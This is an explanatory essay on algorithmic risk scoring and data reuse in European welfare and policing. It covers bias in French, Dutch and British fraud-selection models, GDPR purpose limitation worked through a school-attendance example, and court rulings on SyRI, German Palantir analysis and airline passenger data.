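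In France, people on the lowest incomes receive benefits with the most complicated rules and have to report their circumstances most often, so they make more mistakes. A model that accurately predicts mistakes will therefore direct investigators towards the poor. Fifteen organisations challenged the French system before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, in October 2024. They argue that it discriminates and intrudes too far on privacy. The fund responds that the score only selects files and that a person checks them.

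Amsterdam tried hardest to avoid these problems. The city left sex, age and nationality out of its model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, consulted welfare recipients and tested for bias before using the model. The first version still wrongly flagged foreigners and men too often, because other inputs can act as proxies. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) defines a proxy as a seemingly neutral feature, such as a postal code, that correlates with a protected one, such as ethnicity. The developers gave some training cases more weight than others, which reduced the bias in tests. But in the pilot, on new applicants, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, so the city dropped it.

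Auditors and agencies can also disagree because they measure fairness differently. Suppose 20% of claims in one group are incorrect and 10% in another, with 1,000 people in each. A model catches 80% of the incorrect claims and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones in both groups. Honest people therefore face the same risk of a wrong flag in either group, yet 67% of flags are right in the first (160 of 240) and only 47% in the second (80 of 170). When the share of incorrect claims differs between groups, no imperfect model can equalise the share of incorrect claims caught, the share of correct claims flagged and the share of flags that are right. An agency should therefore choose its measure before it sees the results, and explain the choice. The chance of a wrong flag matters most to an honest claimant.

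### Britain's test on Universal Credit

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning since 2021 to assess requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes the tool as a classifier that estimates risk before the department pays. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal fairness analysis released to the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP had not tested for bias by race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. It saw no immediate concern about discrimination because staff make the final decision.

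In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected group. The department's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a live test of a model that selects claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claim is correct. Both statements can be true because a review is not formally a fraud investigation, but a claimant under review still has to prove that the claim is correct.

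The department has a substantial case for the reviews. It says they have stopped more than £1 billion in incorrect payments, that this total will reach £13.6 billion by 2030, and that catching errors early keeps people out of debt. Better selection could also help honest claimants. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, by CPAG, a charity that campaigns against child poverty, reports that when the programme began, the department expected to find something wrong in about 30% of reviewed claims. About 70% of reviews would therefore trouble people whose claims were correct. A model that picked out incorrect claims more accurately would trouble fewer of these people for the same savings. Caseworkers who choose claims by instinct may also be biased, and their reasoning is harder to audit than a model's.

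Reviews burden claimants even when staff make every decision. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes a claimant whom the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reviewed repeatedly although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that the department told MPs its AI for finding fraud would learn from past cases, and admitted that the AI contained bias. Past cases reflect past choices about whom to check. A live test could measure the effect if the department also reviewed a random group, limited how often it selects the same person, and published the selection and error rates that an MP had asked for.

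### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Amsterdam's developers had to know who was foreign to discover that their model treated foreigners differently. Other agencies don't have the data for such tests, or collected it for a purpose that doesn't cover them. The DWP could not publish selection rates by religion without finding out claimants' religion. Purpose limitation protects people from having such facts used against them, but it can also hide discrimination.

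Supporters of testing argue that deleting sensitive fields only hides the bias from an agency, because proxies remain in the data. But the Dutch affair supports the worry that agencies will misuse sensitive data they hold. The benefits office obtained nationality data for a legitimate reason, kept more of it than it needed and used it to select suspects. Later officials would face the same temptation with a database of claimants' ethnicity or health, even if it was built to prove that a model is fair.

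European law allows some tests. Nationality, age and sex are not special categories under the GDPR, so an agency may use them for testing if it has a legal basis and meets the other rules, including purpose limitation. Using data on ethnicity, religion or health requires an exception, such as one for statistics under a law with suitable safeguards. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added another exception. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must also restrict access to the data, share it with no other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. British law has an exception for monitoring equality of treatment, but organisations may not use the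 data for decisions about a particular person, and people can demand that an organisation stop processing their data.

An agency can reduce the conflict by leaving the sensitive data with another body. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, selected students for checks on whether they really lived away from their parents, and held no data on their origins. In 2024 the national statistics office linked DUO's file to its own records and returned only group totals, so DUO did not learn any student's background. The totals showed that students with a non-European migration background had been far more likely to face a check. Totals can still expose people in very small groups, so the statistics office has to suppress the figures for those groups. It must also refuse to send individual records back. Germany's constitutional court struck down such transfers from statistics to administration in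 its 1983 census decision.

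## Testing a new use under European data protection law

Under the GDPR, an agency in the European Union that wants to reuse records must establish that their original purpose was specific enough. The new use must also be compatible with that purpose, unless the people concerned consent or a law permits it. With few exceptions, those people must be told before the new use starts. Police and prosecutors follow a separate directive when they investigate crime, but benefit, tax and education offices normally work under the GDPR.

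Suppose a country pays child benefit only for children who live there, and its schools record attendance. The benefits agency wants the attendance records so that a machine learning model can choose which families to review. The agency reasons that a child who has missed several weeks of school may have moved abroad without the parents reporting it.

### Was the first purpose specific enough?

In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (*Digi*, 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union said that an organisation must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data, and must state them clearly. A school that told parents it records attendance "to follow up unexplained absences and enforce compulsory schooling" would meet this requirement. A school that wrote "to improve services" probably would not, because parents could not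 tell what it might do with the data.

The regulators' fullest guidance on this step is Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation, by the Article 29 Working Party (2013), the group of EU national data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018. It interprets the 1995 directive, but the GDPR's compatibility test closely follows the Opinion. *European Regulators Opine on Purpose Limitation Principle* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2013) summarises its advice to avoid generic descriptions such as "marketing", "IT-security" and "further research", and to break general purposes into sub-purposes. A school, for example, might list contacting parents on the day of an unexplained absence, reporting persistent truancy to the education authority, and counting pupils for funding, so that anyone can compare a proposed use with each item.

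If the schools used vague wording, the agency cannot treat it as permission for any use. Under the Opinion, an assessor has to work out the real purpose from the circumstances, such as why schools keep registers and what parents would understand the registers to be for.

Naming a technique does not state a purpose either. In *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, Funta and Kohlenz (2026) doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough as a purpose, because people have to be able to foresee what an organisation will do with their data. They study the sales industry and treat training, validating and applying a model as separate stages, each of which may change the purpose. "Training a model on attendance data" likewise describes the agency's method, while its purpose is to choose families for review.

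### What the court means by compatible

The *Digi* case involved a copied database and no machine learning. After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. Digi did not delete the copy when the tests ended. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" got into the copy, which held data on about 322,000 people, and told the company. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000). Digi challenged the fine, and a Budapest court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

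In Digi (C-77/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that storing existing data in a new database is "further processing", whatever its purpose. If the new purpose differs from the original one, there must be a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between them, and the new use must not depart from people's legitimate expectations. Digi's use of a copy of customer data for testing appeared to meet this standard, because errors in the customer database could disrupt the service that customers had signed up for. But Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests required, and its explanation that it had forgotten to delete the data made no difference.

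An agency that copies records from several bodies into one database has to justify the copy before anyone searches it. Its permission to keep the copy can also expire. For example, if the agency made the copy to test its matching software, it must delete the copy when the tests end.

According to a commentary published by Lexxion, the court regrettably left open which legal basis a secondary use needs. The GDPR's preamble states that a compatible use needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed the collection, yet the court repeated that all processing must meet one of the conditions in Article 6, such as consent or a public task. The cautious course is to record a legal basis for the new use even if it is compatible. In the attendance example, the benefits agency is obtaining the records for the first time, so it needs its own legal basis.

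### Attendance records under the five factors

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for judging whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose: the link between the purposes, the context of the collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for people, and the safeguards.

In the example, the link between the purposes is weak because schools use attendance records to get children back into class, while the agency wants to know where the children live. Describing both purposes broadly, for instance as "the welfare of children", does not make the link specific or close, since an assessor could connect almost any two public purposes that way.

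The context also counts against the transfer. Parents have to send their children to school and explain absences, so they cannot avoid creating the records. A father who tells a teacher that his daughter is too anxious to come to school expects help and is unlikely to expect a benefits review.

As for the nature of the data, the records concern children, and the reasons for absence may include illness and religious holidays. Under the court's ruling on the Lithuanian declarations of interests, data that indirectly reveals a person's health or religion falls into the special categories. The agency would therefore also need an exception under Article 9.

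The consequences depend on how often the model is wrong. Suppose 2,000 of 200,000 children have moved abroad without anyone telling the agency. Based on long absences, the model flags 1,500 of them, along with 2% of the 198,000 children who still live in the country, or 3,960 children. About 73% of the reviews would then involve families who had done nothing wrong, many of them with a seriously ill child. If the agency suspended payments during a review, these families would lose money when they most needed it.

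The agency could reduce the harm by encrypting the records, limiting who sees them, and having staff look for an innocent explanation before they contact a family. The Opinion allows strong safeguards to make up for some weakness on the other factors, but these safeguards would not make the two purposes more closely related. The transfer is therefore probably incompatible. The GDPR gives the factors no weights, so reasonable assessors can disagree about closer cases.

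Each row below changes one fact and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Changed fact | Factor most affected | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit is payable only for children who attend school | Link | The purposes are now close, and the use may well be compatible |
| Schools tell parents at enrolment that the agency will use the records | Context | For new records, benefit reviews become an original purpose, and the question is whether schools may lawfully collect data for it. Older records are unaffected |
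| Schools send only the names of pupils who have left the school roll | Nature of the data | The case is stronger, because the list reveals no illness or religion, but the link is still indirect |
| The agency looks for families who are owed extra benefit | Consequences | The case is stronger, because families gain, but the agency still receives sensitive data |
| A statistics office matches the records and returns only totals | Safeguards | The use is compatible as statistics, provided nobody uses the records or results to make decisions about particular families |

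The option in the last row is the safest way to find out whether the plan is worth pursuing. If the totals show that few children with long absences have moved abroad, the agency can drop the plan without looking at any family's record.

### When the new use is incompatible

An agency can use data for an incompatible purpose if people consent. But according to the GDPR's preamble, consent given to a public authority is unlikely to be free, because of the imbalance of power between the authority and the individual. Parents who depend on a benefit may feel unable to refuse the office that pays it. Parents who have moved abroad and kept claiming would have a strong reason to refuse, so the agency would mostly receive records of families it had no need to review.

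The remaining option is legislation, which must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the objectives in Article 23, including public security, the prevention of crime, taxation and social security. Reducing wrongful benefit payments clearly qualifies. Drafting a law narrow enough to be proportionate is harder, and courts have struck down several that were not.

Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* describes a Swedish civil case in which one side wanted to use the other's electronic staff register, kept for tax control, as evidence. The Court of Justice treated this as a change of purpose. It held that even when the law lets a judge order disclosure, the judge must weigh the workers' interests and consider whether less data would be enough.

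### Telling people: the Bara case

*Smaranda Bara and Others v Președintele Casei Naționale de Asigurări de Sănătate* (2015), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned the duty to inform people. Romania's tax authority had sent data on self-employed people's declared income to the national health insurance fund, which used it to demand unpaid contributions. This did not involve machine learning. Bara and others objected that nobody had told them about the transfer or asked for their consent.

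The government pointed to a statute that required public bodies to give the health funds the data needed to certify that someone was insured. But people without taxable income could also be insured, so the national court had concluded that income was not part of that data. The two bodies had set out the details of the transfer only in a 2007 protocol that was never officially published. The EU court held that the protocol was not a legislative measure and so could not remove the duty to inform people. The tax authority should have told taxpayers that it was passing on their data, and the fund should have told them what data it was processing and why.

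The judges did not decide whether the two purposes were compatible, and some of the applicants may have owed the money. The judges reasoned that people who do not know about a transfer cannot use their rights to see the data, correct it or object. In the attendance example, for instance, a teacher's typing error could lead to a benefits review, and a family that never learns where the agency got its information has no way to find the error.

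The judgment applied the 1995 directive, but the GDPR imposes similar duties. The schools would have to inform parents before passing on the records, and the agency would have to inform them about the data it obtained. The GDPR still exempts a recipient from this duty when a law expressly provides for its access to the data and protects people's interests. A statute that lets schools share "data necessary for administering benefits" would have the same fault as the Romanian one. A published law that names attendance records and sets out safeguards might exempt the agency from writing to every family, but the agency should still write because few parents read new statutes.

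### The UK's list of compatible uses

Legislatures can also change the compatibility test. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then moved the five factors into a separate article and added an annex listing uses that count as compatible without anyone having to weigh those factors. These uses include detecting, investigating or preventing crime, safeguarding vulnerable people, responding to emergencies, assessing or collecting tax, and complying with a legal obligation. Ministers can extend the list with Parliament's approval if the new use is necessary for one of the public objectives in Article 23.

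A British version of the benefits agency could argue that it needs attendance records to detect fraud, which is a crime. If it is right, the weak link between the purposes and the parents' expectations would no longer count in the compatibility test. The main question would then be whether the records are necessary to detect fraud. An agency that expects to find mainly honest mistakes would struggle to show that it is detecting crime. The agency could not use the condition for tax either, because child benefit is a payment, not a tax.

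Under the Act, a listed use counts as compatible, but the organisation still needs a legal basis for it. The rules on accuracy, data minimisation and informing people also continue to apply. If the organisation originally collected the data by consent, it can rely on the list only if nobody could reasonably expect it to ask for consent again.

The list is most useful in urgent cases. A teacher who suspects abuse should not have to work through five factors before calling social services. But "crime" covers offences from kidnapping to false benefit claims, and the annex treats an enquiry about one suspect the same as a search of every pupil's records. Singapore's parliament, by contrast, let police access contact-tracing data only for seven categories of serious offence.

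### The EU's Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. It would keep the five factors but make them easier to avoid in some cases. The GDPR already provides that further use for research, statistics or public archives is "not … incompatible" with the original purpose. A draft in the *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, is dated 22 June and would make such use compatible regardless of Article 6(4), subject to safeguards.

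For research, this clarifies the existing rule more than it changes it, so a lot depends on what counts as research. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that the package would give the GDPR its first definition of research. The June draft requires research to be autonomous, independent and methodical, but allows public authorities to commission or conduct it. Under these terms, a benefits agency could plausibly study why children miss school. It could hardly present choosing families to review as research, because that is a decision about those families.

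The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Information would no longer have been personal for an organisation that could not identify the people it described, so purpose limitation would not have applied to its use of that information. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council decided to keep the present definition. The digital rights network EDRi, in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), had welcomed an earlier compromise for dropping several of the most dangerous changes but still called for the whole package to be rejected.

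The sharpest dispute is about AI. In *AI*, the privacy group noyb reads the Council's October text as making almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, because a company's interest would normally prevail. The June draft was more cautious. Its preamble kept the balancing of a company's interests against people's rights and indicated that public authorities should look to their public tasks for a legal basis. Even if noyb is right, the provision concerns the legal basis, and the court in *Digi* treated purpose limitation as a separate requirement. A company would still have to show that the new use was compatible with the original purpose, unless the final law exempted it.

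The June draft would also exempt some small organisations, such as craftsmen and sports clubs, from giving people certain information. Its preamble excludes public authorities from this exemption, so they would still have the duty that the Romanian agencies neglected.

None of these changes is law yet, so agencies in the EU should still apply the existing test. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy, which noyb's *Ranking* analyses. On 27 November, Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* still described the negotiations as upcoming.

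### Is purpose limitation obsolete?

Around the time the EU adopted the GDPR, several scholars argued that purpose limitation could not work for data-driven systems. One of them, Tal Zarsky, argued in *Incompatible* (2017) that analysts of large datasets often find useful patterns that nobody was looking for when the data was collected, so they cannot name their purposes in advance. If they must name them anyway, they can either give up such discoveries or choose a purpose so broad that it limits nothing.

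Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova, in *Regime Change?* (2016), argued that much of the value of data comes from reusing it. They wanted regulators to focus less on permission at collection and more on holding organisations responsible for what they do with data. They also thought the GDPR's provisions on statistics and research left room for such reuse. Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins went further in *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis* (2016). They proposed dropping the separate purpose test and checking at every stage whether the organisation has a legitimate interest in what it is doing.

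In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), the lawyer Michèle Finck and the computer scientist Asia Biega defended both principles and argued that data-driven systems could work with far less data than they use. An organisation can state what a system is for, measure how well it does that job, and test how much data it can remove before the results get worse. They acknowledged that the law gives little guidance on how to do this and that using less data can involve trade-offs.

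The phrase "improving services" is a difficult case for both sides. Suppose an education ministry keeps every attendance record to improve services, and the benefits agency asks for the records. Under Moerel and Prins's approach, an assessor would ignore the phrase and weigh the agency's interest in benefit reviews against the families' interests. With 73% of the reviews going to the wrong families, the families' interests might well prevail. But the agency would usually do the weighing itself, and parents could not have foreseen this use when they explained their children's absences.

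Under Finck and Biega's approach, the ministry would first have to replace "improving services" with a measurable purpose, such as contacting parents within a day of an unexplained absence. That purpose requires the date, the child's name and a telephone number, but not the reason for an absence three years ago. Nobody can show that a record is unnecessary for "improving services", because some service might one day improve with it. The purposes in the Dutch fraud register's manual had the same weakness.

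The Court of Justice was sceptical of similar wording in its 2023 judgment on Meta Platforms and Germany's competition authority. The case concerned Facebook's practice of combining its users' data with records of what they did on other sites and apps. The judges doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh the users' interests, given the scale of the processing and that users could not reasonably expect it. They were deciding whether Meta had a legitimate interest, the same test that Moerel and Prins would rely on, so vague aims can fail that test too.

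Zarsky's objection is strongest for exploratory work. Researchers who search attendance records for unknown causes of truancy cannot list their findings beforehand, and the exception for research and statistics exists partly for them. The objection is weak where an organisation wants to single people out. The benefits agency knows that it is looking for children who have moved abroad, and it can state that purpose even if it uses machine learning. The regulators took a similar view in 2013, concluding that organisations would almost always need specific opt-in consent for big data analysis that directly affects individuals, according to a law firm's summary in ICANN's *Article 29 WP Clarifies Purpose Limitation Principles*. Public agencies can rarely rely on consent, so for them the equivalent is a specific law.

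Finck and Biega's evidence is also limited because it comes largely from systems that personalise content, such as film recommendations, where a slightly worse result does little harm. A benefits agency that removes a field may wrongly select more families, so it has to measure the effect on its own cases and for each group. But that test may show that extra records barely improve predictions, as researchers found when they tried to predict births from Dutch registers.

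## Writing limits that courts accept

When a new use of records is incompatible with the original purpose and consent is not an option, an agency in Europe needs a statute. Such a statute usually affects many people whom nobody suspects, because officials have to search everyone's records to find the few that matter. Between 2020 and 2023, three courts reviewed such laws, on Dutch welfare fraud, air passengers and German police databases. All three accepted that the state may combine and analyse records for these aims. They were concerned about what the laws left open, such as which data officials could use, what had to happen before a search, how the software worked and who checked it.

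### SyRI

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for fraud in benefits and taxes and for breaches of labour law. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), municipalities, the tax office, two national benefits agencies, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could form a partnership and ask the social affairs minister to run a project. Police and prosecutors could not take part, but they could ask for the results. The law listed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and permits. A project worked like this:

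1. The partners sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data for municipalities.
2. The foundation pseudonymised the files, which means that it replaced names, citizen numbers and addresses with codes. It kept a key that could reverse this.
3. Software compared the linked files with a risk model, a list of indicators each worth some number of points. Rarer indicators earned more points. Anyone whose points reached a preset cut-off became a potential hit.
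4. The foundation used the key to identify the potential hits and sent their data to analysts at the labour inspectorate. It then had four weeks to destroy its own files.
5. The analysts chose which hits deserved investigation, and the minister sent the partners a risk report on each. The report could stay in a register for two years.

The government gave the example of an indicator that flagged a person who received social assistance as a single adult but a healthcare allowance as part of a married couple. Suppose this mismatch earned three points, an unexplained jump in the person's bank balance earned two, and the cut-off was four. Neither fact alone would produce a hit, but both together would. Pseudonymisation kept staff from browsing the records of people with low scores, but the foundation restored the names of people with high scores before anyone had checked whether the scores made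 sense.

The government described the model as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The judges could not confirm this because the government refused to disclose the model. But they accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning or data mining at the time, although the law would have allowed both.

Officials had matched records in similar ways for years before SyRI got its own legal basis in 2014. In the Waterproof project, which began in 2005, they compared water consumption with housing records to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. After 2014, the government launched five SyRI projects, including two in Rotterdam, one in Capelle aan den IJssel and one in Haarlem. It confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The claimants argued that the projects had achieved nothing, and the newspaper de Volkskrant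 had reported in June 2019 that SyRI had not yet exposed any fraudsters.

### Why the Dutch court rejected the SyRI law

Several civil society groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled on whether the SyRI law complied with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life and allows the state to interfere only when doing so has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as the country's economic wellbeing.

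Nobody disputed the government's figures of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud, and the judges agreed that this fraud created a pressing need to act. They also held that the government did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked. A system can therefore pass this part of the test without having caught anyone, so an agency that wants to know whether its matching is worthwhile has to evaluate it separately.

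The law failed at the next step, which required a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The first reason was that it did not disclose which facts counted as signs of fraud, how the model combined them or how officials had validated the model. People flagged in a risk report could hardly contest it, and would learn of it only if they asked to see the register or an investigation followed. The judges also saw a risk that the model would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and they could not check whether the government had dealt with that risk. The analysts' review did not reassure them, because the government kept the review's method secret too. In paragraph 6.95, they concluded that nobody could tell whether the intrusion was proportionate without insight into the indicators and the model, or at least other legal safeguards to make up for the secrecy.

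The government had kept the model secret so that people could not change their behaviour to avoid detection. This worry is reasonable for some indicators. Fraudsters who knew that the model looked for sudden jumps in a bank balance could deposit the money slowly. The reference to other safeguards suggests that a government need not publish everything. It could publish the types of data and the general method, and show the exact points and cut-off to an independent body with the power to stop a project.

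The second reason was too little regard for purpose limitation and data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should use no more data than it needs. The judges found the law's stated purpose specific enough, but its 17 broad categories covered almost any personal data, and each partner decided only whether its own files were necessary. The tax office could conclude that incomes were relevant, and a municipality could conclude that addresses were relevant, without either asking what the combined files would reveal. No independent body reviewed the whole combination beforehand. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The government had assessed the effects on privacy only when it wrote the law, not for each project. The judges held in paragraph 6.106 that these safeguards were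 insufficient.

The judges in the SyRI case did not decide whether the law was clear enough for people to foresee its effects, whether a risk report was an automated decision of the kind the GDPR restricts, or whether SyRI broke other specific GDPR rules. They also declined to order the government to disclose its risk models or destroy all the data. Most importantly for what followed, they struck down only the provisions on SyRI itself and left in place Section 64 of the same act, which lets public bodies exchange data in partnerships against fraud. The government did not appeal, so no higher court has confirmed or corrected the reasoning.

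### Police data in Hesse and Hamburg

The German state of Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham software in 2017 and passed a law for it in 2018. Its government argued that valuable clues went unnoticed because police kept their data in separate systems, a problem that had become obvious during the murders committed by the neo-Nazi group NSU. The platform automatically drew on three police databases, including a case management system that also covers witnesses, people who file complaints and people involved in traffic accidents.

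According to figures from Hesse's interior ministry, reported in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), 2,099 people had access to the platform and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of these, they used a clause that allowed analysis as a precaution against serious crime, before any specific danger had arisen. Hamburg had a similar law but had not yet used it. bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court* notes that Hesse used an ordinary algorithm, though its law was broad enough to allow AI.

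The judges began with the rules for reusing data. The purpose stays the same if the same authority uses the data for the same task and to protect the same interests, such as people's lives. Police may then use the data as a lead without again meeting the conditions for collecting it. Any other use, including any use of data that another authority collected, changes the purpose and needs its own legal basis.

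The judges allow officials to reuse data from intrusive surveillance for a new purpose only if the constitution would let them collect it again for that purpose by similarly intrusive means. Suppose police tap a suspected kidnapper's phone. If the tap reveals plans for a murder, the murder squad may use the recording, because the threat to life would justify a tap. If it reveals that the suspect's cousin works without declaring her wages, the benefits agency may not use it, because undeclared wages would not justify a tap. Even for a serious crime, the recording must provide a specific basis for further investigation. The rules are stricter for data from bugged homes and hacked computers, where every reuse requires a danger at least as specific as the one needed to justify collecting the data.

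Officials can apply these rules only if they know where each piece of data came from. Witnesses at the hearing agreed that police were not labelling the data, although the law required labels. The judges did not rule on whether Hesse and Hamburg had broken the rules on purpose, because the complainants had not argued the point in enough detail.

The test also does little to protect routine records. Police could easily ask a witness for her address again, so few new uses of the address would fail the test. The judgment's reasoning about automated analysis is therefore important for data fusion. The judges reasoned that purpose limitation dates from a time when people read and linked files by hand, which restricted how much the police could learn. Software removes that restriction and can produce profiles of someone's movements, habits and relationships that no officer could have compiled.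 Analysis can therefore be a separate intrusion that needs its own justification, even if every record it uses is lawful.

How much justification it needs depends on how much the statute permits.

| What the statute allows | What it must require before a search |
|---|---|
| Wide-ranging data and methods that can produce detailed profiles | An identifiable danger to especially important interests, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
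| Data and methods narrow enough to make the intrusion clearly less serious | Either an identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight or the protection of especially important interests |
| Only what police could realistically have found by hand, or only a search for dangerous places | Compliance with purpose limitation may be enough |

A danger is identifiable when specific facts indicate what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and who is likely to be involved. Knowing from experience that a type of crime often recurs is not enough.

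The laws in Hesse and Hamburg belonged in the first row because they hardly limited the data or the methods. Yet their precautionary clauses required only a "justified individual case" and a link to a list of serious offences. Hesse said that its police were more careful in practice, and before each search looked for facts suggesting that a crime had occurred and that similar ones would follow. The judges replied that such limits count only if they are in the law. They declared Hamburg's clause void and let Hesse use its own until 30 September 2023 under strict conditions. The clauses that allowed analysis to avert a danger remained in force.

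### Self-learning systems

Hamburg's legislators tried to exclude AI by changing the word "analysis" to "interpretation". The Federal Constitutional Court found no real difference between the two words. It judges a power by the most intrusive use the text permits, including uses that depend on future technology. A statute that allows "automated analysis" without further limits must therefore meet the standard for machine learning, even if the agency only matches names.

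The judges worried that self-learning systems can create their own profiles of suspicious people, that officials may be unable to trace how they do so, and that private or foreign suppliers might gain access to the data unnoticed. They therefore allowed police to use such systems only with special procedural safeguards. If a law allows analysis before there is an identifiable danger, it must explicitly exclude self-learning systems.

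The EU's highest court had gone further eight months earlier, in a case about airline passenger data. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit, which looks for possible terrorists and serious criminals by comparing the data with databases and "pre-determined" criteria. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022, case C-817/19), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the word "pre-determined" rules out machine learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The court added that if nobody can understand why a program picked out a passenger, officials cannot properly review the result and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it in court.

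It is less clear whether the judgment bars a model that engineers train once, test and then freeze. Such a model does not change its own criteria, and a human can approve each new version. But if it has thousands of weights that nobody can interpret, the objection about explanations applies. A short list of rules that analysts derive from a model and then check by hand would be much easier to defend. The judgment interprets one directive, so it does not automatically apply to welfare or tax systems. However, the German judges cited it when discussing why self-learning systems are hard to scrutinise.

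The Court of Justice of the EU upheld the passenger scheme by reading the directive narrowly. The unit that processes the data may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that authorities are looking for or have put under alert, because searching every security database could produce detailed profiles of people who merely want to fly. The criteria for flagging passengers must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt, and must not disadvantage people, even indirectly, because of characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. A person must check every match against clear written standards and pass it on only if there is reasonable suspicion. The court also cut how long states may keep most passengers' data from five years to six months and required independent approval for later use, as *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains.

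### What governments did next

The Dutch government sent parliament a bill on data-sharing partnerships in April 2020, less than three months after the SyRI judgment. Opponents called it "Super SyRI". In 2021 the Dutch data protection regulator advised the Senate to reject the bill, warning that it could lead to mass surveillance. The Senate passed an amended version in 2024, and it took effect in 2025. The act allows four existing partnerships to pool data and analyse it automatically. These partnerships deal with financial crime, unexplained wealth, organised crime, and people with complex problems involving both care and safety. Some private parties, such as banks, can take part.

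The act addresses some of the court's criticisms of SyRI. It sets out each partnership's purpose, members and types of data and, with exceptions, requires a public explanation of the patterns and indicators behind an automated analysis. Each partnership also has a committee that advises on whether its work is lawful, but the committee cannot stop a project, and neither could SyRI's steering group.

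German politicians also took their court's judgment as guidance. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced plans to prepare a legal basis for VeRA, the state's own Palantir-based system, as Euro Security reported. Bavaria passed it in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg adopted a similar law in November 2025. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of such legislation in the states and at federal level. He points out that the judges had asked for corrections rather than a ban, as they had in almost three dozen earlier decisions on how security agencies use information. At the end of August 2026, federal bills proposed giving the same kind of power to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the federal police, according to Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*. She objects that the bills don't stop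 officers from searching everyone's data to find a few suspects, and that they leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered.

The new laws are also being challenged. The civil liberties organisation GFF, which helped bring the 2023 case, has filed two more constitutional complaints, and Bäuerle reported in September 2026 that complaints were pending against two of the new laws. Pfeffer (2026) notes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that the tools also usually count as high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act. She considers many of the constitutional limits still unsettled.

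### Did governments learn to share less?

The rulings may have taught governments to legislate more carefully, but they mostly have not reduced governments' legal powers to share and analyse data. Dutch partnerships gained a new statute, and more German police forces are now allowed to run automated analysis than in 2023. But SyRI ended, and the EU court cut the storage of passenger data. Legal powers are also a poor measure of how much governments use them. If Hesse published how many searches it now runs under each clause, people could compare the numbers with the 14,000 cases a year that it reported in 2022.

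It is doubtful that the new laws are more careful. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, observe that the German judges showed legislators in detail how to make data analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which databases to include, but that legislators have made little use of this advice. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the laws violate the constitution even before police run a search, because they let police merge data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool without setting time limits or conditions for storing it.

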